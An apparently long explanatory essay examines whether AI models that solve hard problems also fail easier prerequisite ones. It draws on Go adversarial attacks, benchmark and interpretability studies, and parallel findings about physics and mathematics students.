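The repairs made the attack harder. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attack had won 97.3% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. So by mid-2024 the gap had narrowed but not closed. KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to think this alone would solve the problem.

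The researchers found another weakness, they called it the gift attack. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo would give away two stones in situations where it then needed to capture one back, which this rule forbade. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The gift attack is closer to a true hard-to-easy inconsistency than the ring trick, because every game requires players to make only legal moves. KataGo did so, and its network receives an input marking the moves forbidden by the rule the attack exploits. But it failed to take that rule into account a few moves in advance. Doing so is harder than obeying the rule, but Cohen says that people easily avoid the mistake.

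### Easy questions and hard questions in an exam

Researchers can find simple mistakes in language models without training an attacker. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. For each kind, they chose a feature that makes the task harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and used people's judgements of difficulty to put the tasks on a common scale.

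The models generally did worse on questions that were harder for humans, but they made errors at every level of difficulty, even the easiest. A user therefore couldn't choose a range of simple questions and trust every answer. All the models were from 2023 or earlier, so the result describes older systems.

Sums with few carries are fairly close to being prerequisites for sums with many, because both need the same single-digit additions and column method. But the study compared groups of questions, not matched pairs like those in ConsisEval, so it doesn't establish hard-to-easy inconsistencies.

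In *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), several frontier models did worse on medium physics problems than on hard ones. The researchers collected 11,586 problems that students use to train for olympiads and rated them from 1 to 7, counting levels 4 and 5 as medium and levels 6 and 7 as hard. They attribute the result to the models' training on olympiad material.

This explanation is plausible, although the researchers took problems from students' daily practice materials partly to avoid ones in the models' training data. But those materials included textbooks and past competition papers. The hardest problems may have come disproportionately from well-known competitions, in which case more of them may have been in the training data.

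The ratings may also be unreliable. The researchers kept any difficulty labels a source already had, so a problem labeled "hard" in one book might be labeled "medium" in another. For the remaining problems, experts assigned levels using, in part, the length of the solution and the amount of text a language model produced while solving the problem. Length is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since some long problems are routine and some short ones require an unusual idea.

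Some of the overall scores are also puzzling. The best model, Grok-4.2, answered 33.7% of the problems correctly, but if we weight its scores in the five subjects by the number of problems in each, we get 31.6%. OpenAI's older model o3-mini, which can't read images and so worked without the diagrams, scored 26.2%, while GPT-5.2, which had the diagrams, scored 24.0%. A difference of a few points between medium and hard problems would therefore be weak evidence of anything.

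Fifteen prize-winning students averaged 48.5%, based on their usual training records. The problems came from the practice materials of 15 prize-winning students. If these were the same students, they may have had an advantage over the models.

Whatever caused the reversal, the medium problems are not prerequisites of the hard ones, since the rating system doesn't require a level 6 problem to build on a level 4 one. To find hard-to-easy inconsistencies, researchers would have to break each hard problem into its parts and test models on those parts, as Gao and colleagues did with university exams.

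### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, tested models on a single short question. Alice has some number of brothers and some number of sisters. "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is his sister too. (The question assumes that all the children have the same parents.)

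The researchers put four versions of the question to each model. They asked GPT-4 each version 60 times and repeated the test with three sets of instructions, one of which encouraged careful thought. GPT-4 was almost always right on version 4 and almost always wrong on version 3. The instructions made little difference.

| Version | Alice has | Correct answer | Last number plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
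| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 | 2 |

Chance can't explain such a large difference. If GPT-4 had understood the family and made only occasional slips, it should have done about equally well on both versions. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is fragile, though not absent. The large models usually gave correct reasoning when they answered correctly, but they often gave confident and persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

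The researchers describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but the order in which they mention brothers and sisters changes too. This could matter because, as the last column of the table shows, a solver that always added one to the last number would be right on version 4 and wrong on version 3, just as GPT-4 was. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but we can't tell from these two versions whether the numbers or the order caused the difference in its results. Asking about "1 brother and 4 sisters" would separate the two.

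To find out what the models were getting wrong, the researchers kept the description of the family and changed the final question. The three control questions were:

- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many girls are there in total?

The models did well on all three controls, so the researchers ruled out trouble with reading the question, simple addition or basic family relations. The third control is the most informative, because its answer is also Alice's number of sisters plus one. But all four versions of it mention the sisters first, while two of the four original versions mention the brothers first. A model could therefore get every version of the control right by adding one to the first number.

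The control question about girls is nearly a prerequisite of the original question, since the sisters of Alice's brother are all the girls in the family. The models passed the simpler task and failed the one built on it, which is a compositionality gap rather than a hard-to-easy inconsistency. Nezhurina and colleagues contrast this failure with the same models' high scores on much harder exams, and with claims that they can solve olympiad problems. But a solver can prove a number theory theorem without working out who is whose sister, so the family question is not a prerequisite for those harder tasks.

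The variation in GPT-4's results between versions of the problem is better evidence about its understanding than the contrast with its exam results. Anyone who sees that Alice is one of her brother's sisters can use that fact with any numbers, in either order, but GPT-4 evidently didn't use it every time it applied.

In a later version of the study, the performance of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also fluctuated strongly across versions of the family problem, so writing out intermediate steps had not removed the weakness by early 2025. Both models are now old, but a newer model that answers the original question correctly may have learned the answer from discussions of the study, because the question has been public since 2024. A new test would need families and relationships that nobody has published.

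### Short questions about everyday life

SimpleBench, which also appeared in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense more than specialist knowledge. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is frying. The question includes enough numbers to calculate how many cubes went in during the third minute, but the task is to say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of that minute. The answer is none, because the cubes melt in the hot pan.

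Nine people averaged about 84% on the test. When the test launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 42%. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%, cutting the gap from about 42 percentage points to 8. With only nine people in the comparison, an 8-point gap may not mean much.

A model can do the small calculation in the ice cube question correctly and still give the wrong answer. Calculating an average doesn't require knowing that ice melts. A model that makes this mistake has failed to notice what the question is about, as can people who expect a mathematics problem.

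In early 2026, another question of this kind circulated widely. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. Several well-known models advised walking, often because the distance was so short. They presumably had the information that the car has to be at the car wash, since models can describe how a car wash works, but they failed to use it when the question looked like one about exercise or fuel.

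To plan a day of errands with a car wash between two appointments, a model has to keep track of where the car is. If it gets the whole plan right but then tells the same user to walk to the car wash, it has failed at a simpler task that the harder one contains, which is a hard-to-easy inconsistency. The viral question shows only the failure at the simpler task.

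## Do a model's answers come from one rule or from many shortcuts?

We can learn little about how a model reaches its right answers from a single wrong one, such as the advice to walk to the car wash. Some researchers therefore collect many answers that depend on one concept and ask whether a single rule could have produced them all. Others look for the rule inside the model, and the two methods don't always lead to the same conclusion.

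### Grid puzzles grouped by concept

The coloured-grid puzzles descend from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) points out that a program can solve one ARC puzzle without a robust grasp of the concept behind it. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues therefore wrote 480 easier puzzles in 16 groups, which they describe in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). In the "inside and outside" group, one puzzle might require recolouring the shapes inside a box, and another might require deleting the dots outside it. Anyone who understands the concept should do well on the whole group.

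People did so in 2023, but programs did not. The winner of an earlier ARC competition trailed people by an average of 40 percentage points per concept, and GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts. These results are now out of date. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, o3 got 77.1% of the puzzles right when given the grids as text, compared with 73% for people.

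### Right answers from unintended rules

In the same study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to state the rule they had found as well as produce the new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, so this rule fitted all the examples by accident, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest code number, which happened to be right.

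When o3 or Gemini produced a correct grid from text, the stated rule was unintended or wrong about 27% of the time. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But the researchers couldn't classify roughly another 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap remains uncertain. People also saw colours instead of the numbers given to the models, so they couldn't use Gemini's shortcut.

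When the puzzles were given as images, the models looked worse judged by their answers than by the rules they stated. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

Gemini's sorting procedure was unintended, but it is no less systematic than removing the top and bottom objects. The models' rules also changed from one attempt to the next, which is a better sign of shortcuts than an unintended rule. The researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times and labelled every rule as intended, unintended or wrong. All three attempts got the same label for only about 55% of the puzzles.

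### Ten tests of each rule

*ConceptARC at Scale* tests each rule more thoroughly. A computer program generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For instance, it might combine a box surrounded by dots with "select what is inside" and "turn it green". Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every puzzle and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

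The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%. We can compare this with two extreme cases that have the same overall accuracy:

| | At least one grid right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |
| A solver that finds the full rule or gets nothing right | 63.5% | 63.5% |
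| A solver with an independent 63.5% chance on every grid | almost 100% | 1.1% |

Qwen falls between the two. It may often have had a partial rule that worked on only some grids. Or it may have had the right rule but made copying errors, since a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model that always knows the rule but miscopies one grid in ten on average will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Asking Qwen to state its rules, as the earlier study did, would help to separate these explanations.

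Accuracy also varied widely by concept. Qwen got 83% of the grids right for "center" but 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The counting puzzles may have been unusually awkward, because the solver had to show the count as coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

Three examples may also be too few for some networks to learn the rule. The researchers trained a very small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, that share rose to 58.3%.

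The researchers then examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples, and checked whether puzzles with something in common produced similar activity. They took a puzzle, a second one with the same label and a third with a different label, and counted how often the second was closer to the first than the third was. Chance would give 50%. These are Qwen's results at the layer where grouping by action was strongest:

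| Puzzles share | Closer than a puzzle that doesn't |
|---|---|
| The action (recolour, remove, move) | 73.4% |
| The intended concept | 64.5% |
| The layout | 62.5% |
| The way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

The grouping by action fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that closely resembled one another, so similar-looking grids don't fully explain it. The score for concepts is probably inflated, since half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy", are themselves kinds of action. Spatial concepts such as "inside and outside" are mainly about which objects the solver has to select, and the grouping by object selection was the weakest.

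This suggests that the models have something general, but not quite what the puzzle designers had in mind. A model may group "recolour what is inside" with "recolour what is above" more readily than with "remove what is inside". The researchers didn't alter the models' internal activity to see whether the answers changed, so we don't know whether the models use this grouping to solve the puzzles. They also tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Closed models from the largest companies might be more consistent.

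### Directions that fit no possible map

The single rule that should produce all of a model's answers is easy to state when those answers depend on a street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from shortest routes with the street lengths slightly altered, and one from random walks that ended at the destination. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

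Nearly 100% of each model's top-ranked turns were legal, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would choose a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

A stricter test uses the fact that two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same routes open to them, however they got there. A model with a map should therefore accept the same continuations after both journeys. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the model trained on random walks scored 0.50.

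Next, the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and many could exist only as flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, they recovered a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not simply random.

The weakness showed in practice when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The destination was always still reachable. When they replaced 1% of the turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so only about a third of the trips would have included any detour, and almost every detour must have led to an invalid route.

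GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of equivalent histories.

### Looking for the map inside

A September 2026 reply changes how we should read the map experiment. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activity of the random-walk model, whose directions had produced the impossible map, and found a largely accurate map of Manhattan.

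The researchers averaged the model's activity when the taxi was at each intersection to get a signature for that intersection. With these signatures, they could read the taxi's position on new trips with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To check that the model used the signatures, they chose trips that were one turn from the destination and swapped in the signature of a different intersection, which required a different final turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that was right for the new position. When they used signatures of random intersections instead, it did so 8% of the time. The model's activity also carried information about streets, since for 89.2% of legal turns, the researchers could read from it which intersection the turn would lead to.

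According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model made mistakes because it lost track of its position. More than 4,500 intersection signatures overlap in a small part of the network's activity. On long trips with the destination still far away, which were very rare in the training data, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signature can become stronger than it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, though more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

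The other two models have no such defence:

| Trained on | Score for equivalent histories | Intersections that can be read reliably | Streets that can be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest routes | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The models trained to find short routes gave the most efficient directions but had the worst internal maps. This may be partly because the shortest-route model trained on only 2.9 million routes, while the random-walk model trained on 91 million. The shortest-route model's training data also had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, since it contained only shortest routes.

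Evidence from inside a model can therefore show that a conclusion drawn from its behaviour is wrong. Vafa and colleagues wrongly inferred from the random-walk model's bad directions that it had no coherent map. The model's accurate map didn't make those directions any more useful to a passenger, but finding it changes the diagnosis. The random-walk model probably needs a better way of tracking its position, rather than the map that the shortest-route models need.

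Internal evidence can also mislead. Vafa and colleagues could already read the taxi's position from the shortest-route model's activity in 91% of cases, which might have suggested that the model also had a map. But being able to extract information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The swapped signatures are stronger evidence because swapping them changed what the model did.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

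A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model would apply what it had learned to a new task. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

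The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives directly from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula included the mass of one body but left out the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

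Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. It may have had no law at all, because a program that searches for formulas will find something to fit even a set of bad guesses. The result also isn't a hard-to-easy inconsistency, because predicting orbits doesn't require the law of gravity. Kepler predicted them without knowing about gravity. The experiment does show that a model's excellent predictions are poor evidence that it has Newton's concept of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear and sets out to find it.

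The orbit study also included the board game Othello. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board from a list of moves, the board it drew was often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves. They infer that the model keeps track of just enough of the board to choose a legal move. This is plausible, but the random-walk taxi model also gives similar signatures to intersections with the same legal turns, and it can still tell them apart. So a model could group positions by what it can do next and still have a full map.

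### How models add

Researchers can use addition to look for Ruth's method inside a real model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which parts affected the answer. In the later layers, where the model forms the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

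Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when a number falls in a certain range, or when both numbers are odd. No single neuron determines that 226 − 68 is 158, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and describe it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

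In March 2025, Anthropic published a similar finding about how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer, and another works out the last digit. A review of the company's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares the second path to a lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to an answer ending in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct.

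When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, then carry the one. It presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and separately learned to add. This matters for the grid puzzles because researchers relied on the rules that models stated. The stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked. But carrying the one also gives 95, so a match between a rule and an answer doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer.

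Other studies have found more unified methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a position around a circle with a position along a line, and add them using a "Clock" algorithm. For example, on a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving 8 places forward from 7 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Moving 8 places gives the correct last digit from any starting number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Nikankin's main model. The module works on circular representations of numbers, and the article's opening example is finding the month six months after August.

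These accounts may be partly compatible. The helix study also uses its spirals to model the activity of individual neurons, so a neuron that seems to follow its own small rule could be reading one part of a shared representation. Nikankin and colleagues regard an earlier finding of similar wave-like patterns as only part of a more complex mechanism. The question remains open, and the models in all these studies are small or old by the standards of 2026.

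### Can enough partial rules amount to a concept?

Even if a model's partial rules together gave the right answer to every sum of two numbers below 1,000, the model would still differ from Block's lookup machine, because each rule would cover many sums, including ones the model had never seen. We can't tell whether the model has a concept by counting its rules, since Ruth also relies on many memorised sums. Whether it has one depends on whether the rules work together as one body of knowledge that the model also uses for subtraction, missing numbers and longer sums.

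The evidence on subtraction is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were important only for that operation, while the rest were shared with at least one other. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found clearer sharing in models trained on addition and subtraction, where some circuits perform both operations. This is similar to a pupil using place value both to carry in addition and to borrow in subtraction.

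Longer sums are harder for partial rules. Combining a rough estimate with the last digit works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true answer. That is easy for 36 + 59, but for two ten-digit numbers the estimate must have almost every digit right. The model would need another method, such as carrying, to get that close.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) describe another partial rule in *The Lookahead Limitation*. A model writes an answer from left to right, so it has to determine whether to carry into a column before it has added the columns to the right. They found that models look only one column ahead. This is enough for 47 + 38, because 7 + 8 is more than 9. In 147 + 258, however, the tens add up to exactly 9, so whether to carry into the hundreds depends on the units, which are two columns away.

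When adding two numbers with random digits, a solver that looks only one column ahead can't determine the carry in about 10% of cases. With four numbers this rises to about 30%, because the columns further right can then contribute a carry of up to 3. Baeumel and colleagues found that the models did fairly well with two numbers and failed with several. This kind of solver has part of the concept of carrying, and we can predict which sums it will get wrong.

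Training removes the gaps between partial rules wherever the data contains enough cases to expose them, so the remaining errors should occur in rare cases, such as the rings in Go. But the random-walk taxi model, which had an accurate map, also failed mainly in rare situations. Failures on unusual questions could therefore come from either a collection of shortcuts or a sound representation that the model can't always use. Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening on the model, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they strengthened its signal for the taxi's true position. Strengthening that signal wouldn't have helped much if the model had no map.

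## Do people who understand a subject also fail its easy questions?

If capable people fail easy questions too, such failures can't show that a machine lacks understanding. Engineers get the arithmetic on restaurant bills wrong, and nobody concludes that they learned engineering by rote. We can't edit what is in an engineer's head, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model, so we judge from a mixed record of successes and failures, and usually give the person the benefit of the doubt. A critic who doesn't do the same for a language model seems to apply a double standard.

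Yang and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that people don't have the problem. They call humans "naturally consistent reasoners" and consider it undisputed that anyone proficient in calculus can easily do simpler arithmetic. The school records that Cui and colleagues analysed partly support this, since students who got a question right had usually got its prerequisites right too. But pupils practise arithmetic for years before they start calculus, which makes school mathematics a favourable case for the assumption, much more so than university physics.

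### Three light bulbs at Harvard

Eric Mazur had taught introductory physics at Harvard since 1984, and his students did well on problems he considered difficult. *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007) describes how he came to doubt that this showed understanding. In 1990 he read that students elsewhere could recite Newton's third law, and mostly use it in calculations, without understanding it. Under this law, two bodies always exert equal forces on each other. But when researchers asked about a heavy truck colliding with a light car, many students firmly believed that the truck exerts the larger force.

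Mazur expected his own students to do better and gave them the same test. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they really thought about these things. The class scored hardly better on it than on its midterm exam, which covered rotation, a much harder subject.

He then began to pair easy and hard questions in his exams. In one pair from spring 1991, the hard question showed a circuit with two batteries and three resistors. Students had to calculate a current and a voltage by setting up and solving two equations with Kirchhoff's laws, the standard rules for circuits. The easy question needed no calculation. It showed three identical bulbs, A, B and C, in a row with a battery, and a switch that lets current bypass C when closed. Students had to say whether closing the switch would make five things increase, decrease or stay the same, including the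 brightness of the bulbs and the current from the battery.

With C bypassed, the battery drives current through two bulbs instead of three. If the battery's voltage is V and each bulb has resistance R, the current rises from V/(3R) to V/(2R), a 50% increase. A and B get brighter and C goes out.

The students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulbs, where guessing would have earned about 3. About half the class (52%) had similar scores on both questions, 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs, and only 9% did worse on the calculation. Some students got full marks for the calculation and nothing for the bulbs. Mazur doesn't say how many took the exam, but it was probably more than a hundred, since 121 of his students took a mechanics test in 1990 and 177 did in 1991. He found the same trend in many similar pairs of questions that semester.

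Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because over 40% of the students made the same mistake. They believed that closing the switch leaves the battery's current unchanged and splits it between C and the switch. A student who believes this will say that C gets dimmer, which earns two points, and that most other things stay the same, which earns nothing. The scores had a large peak at exactly 2.

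Students don't strictly need to be able to answer the bulb question to do the calculation. They can write down Kirchhoff's equations and solve them without any picture of what the current does, and many of these students apparently did. Mazur concluded that his Harvard students had memorised recipes without understanding the physics, and that their success could mislead even an experienced teacher. Critics say the same about language models, based on the same kind of evidence.

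### The Force Concept Inventory

The test that surprised Mazur had a successor, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, published for teachers to use. Its 29 multiple-choice questions offer one answer that fits Newton's laws alongside others that fit common sense, such as the belief that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative. More than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students took the test, with results such as these:

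| Course | Students | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 612 | 27% | 48% |
| Honours class taught by Wells, high school | 30 | 42% | 78% |
| Arizona State University, regular | 139 | 52% | 63% |
| Harvard, regular | 186 | not tested | 77% |

Hestenes and colleagues treat a score of 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms, and the average Harvard student was still just below it after a university course. They don't attach much weight to any single answer, because they think somebody who lacks the concept will get some questions right by luck or for bad reasons. They expect somebody who has the concept to answer consistently, "with an occasional lapse at most".

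Swackhamer checked this by interviewing 20 of Wells's students about their choices. Students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. The interviews don't provide exact rates, but they support the earlier conclusion that an examiner can learn more from a wrong answer to an easy question than from a right one.

Some people who knew the physics also missed questions on the test. Harvard students took it on computers that didn't let them return to a question, and some reported noticing a mistake too late to correct it. At Arizona State, Hestenes interviewed 16 new physics graduate students about the questions they had missed. Three of them clearly didn't understand Newton's third law. Only two understood all the physics perfectly, and one of them had missed several questions because of weak English. Ten of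 the 16 had moderate to severe trouble with the English text, often because they overlooked prepositions. The researchers dropped two draft questions that people misread more often than not.

Solving more hard problems doesn't seem to fill the gaps in students' understanding. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students in Korea how many textbook problems they had solved, and the answers ranged from 300 to 2,900, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics but still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems solved had little correlation with their understanding. Students can't remember such numbers accurately, which would hide part of any real correlation, but even 300 problems is plenty of practice.

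Teaching aimed at the concepts worked better. From 1991, Mazur spent about a third of each lecture on short conceptual questions, which students answered alone and then argued about with their neighbours. The class average on the Force Concept Inventory after two months was 78% in 1990, under the old method, and 85% in 1991. He also gave the 1991 class his final exam from 1985, and the average rose from 62.7 to 69.4 out of 100, although he had spent less lecture time solving problems. The two classes that took the exam were six years apart, so other differences could explain some of that rise. Still, lessons on the concepts would probably have helped little if the earlier students had already understood them and had only made careless mistakes.

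### A consistency score for people

None of these studies reports the consistency score that ConsisEval uses, but we can estimate one for people from a pair of questions about light. Light that passes through a narrow slit spreads out and forms bright and dark bands on a screen. For a slit of width a and light of wavelength λ, the first dark band appears at an angle θ where a sin θ = λ.

McDermott (2011), in *Research as a guide for curriculum development*, a collection that includes her 2001 lecture, reports how university students did on two questions that rest on this formula. The first asked about 130 students to calculate the angle for a slit four wavelengths wide. The sine is 1/4, so the angle is about 14°. About 70% of the students got it right. The second showed a pattern with several dark bands and asked whether the slit was wider than the wavelength, narrower or equal to it, and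 why. A dark band visible on the screen is at an angle below 90°, where the sine is less than 1, so the slit must be wider than the wavelength. About 510 students answered this question, including the 130. Some 45% chose "wider", where guessing would give 33%, and only 10% gave a correct explanation. The 130 students who had also been given the calculation did about as well on this question as the others.

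So about 91 of the 130 solved the calculation, and about 13 explained the pattern. Even if all 13 were among the 91, the consistency score would be 13/91, or 14%. If we count the right choice even without an explanation, the score could be at most 64%.

GPT-4 Turbo's far higher score on ConsisEval doesn't show that it is more consistent than a physics student, because ConsisEval's easy questions are mostly about everyday matters, while the question about the pattern requires students to use a formula backwards and explain their answer. The estimate does show that people aren't consistent by nature. Their consistency seems to depend on the subject and how they learned it.

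McDermott's group also asked people to rank five identical bulbs by brightness. One bulb is alone in its circuit, two share a circuit in series and two are in parallel. The single bulb and the parallel pair are equally bright, and the pair in series is dimmer. These are the shares of people who got the ranking right:

| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physics undergraduates in introductory courses | over 1,000 | 15% |
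| School teachers | about 200 | 15% |
| University staff in other sciences and mathematics | about 100 | 15% |
| Graduate teaching assistants in physics | about 55 | 70% |

The undergraduates did equally badly before and after standard teaching on circuits. One common mistake was to think that bulbs use up current, so that less reaches the next bulb. McDermott (2010) adds that people who made this mistake could often state that current is conserved. They knew the correct principle but failed to apply it, much like the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested. That study had no human comparison, and it would be unwise to assume that people's potemkin rate is close to zero.

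### Wrong rules that pass exams

Some pupils do well for years with false rules. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes one of them, a twelve-year-old sixth grader named Benny. Erlwanger was visiting Benny's class to help struggling pupils, and Benny didn't seem to be one. He was progressing much faster than average, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which pupils worked alone through booklets and took a mastery test before moving on (Penn State World Campus).

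Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting in a decimal point, so he wrote 2/10 as 1.2. He also gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, although one of these fractions is less than 1 and the other is more than 2. For 0.3 + 0.4 he gave 0.07, because he thought that two numbers with one digit each after the point must give an answer with two. That rule is correct for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, but not for addition.

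His tests didn't require full marks, and his rules gave enough right answers to pass. When his answer differed from the one in the key, he tended to assume that the two were the same answer in different forms. According to *RYSK* (2011), a blog series on research in mathematics education, Erlwanger's article and others like it became known as "disaster studies".

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found that wrong rules like these are common. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), they analysed subtraction tests from more than 1,300 schoolchildren and catalogued the faulty procedures, or "bugs", that would produce the children's wrong answers. One of the more frequent bugs appears when a pupil has to borrow from a zero, as in 103 − 45:

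1. The pupil can't take 5 from 3, so they borrow from the tens column and make the 3 into 13. Then 13 − 5 = 8.
2. The tens column contains a 0. The pupil changes it to 9, as they should, but forgets that the ten they borrowed has to come from the hundreds. Then 9 − 4 = 5.
3. The 1 in the hundreds column should now be gone, but the pupil copies it down.

The pupil answers 158 instead of 58 for 103 − 45, but will get 8,642 − 3,957 right because it never requires borrowing from a zero. An examiner who saw only these two answers might attribute the mistake to haste, but the pupil will make it again in 204 − 76. The pupil also doesn't notice that taking 45 away from 103 has left more than 103, which suggests that they are following steps without thinking about amounts.

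A consistency test would have given the right result for Benny, unlike the mastery tests. But like the pupil who never carries, he was wrong in a systematic way, since his rules gave him an answer for any fraction, even one he had never seen.

### People who know better

Psychologists have found many people who understand a concept and still fail easy questions about it, as the objection requires. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Shane Frederick discusses a question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

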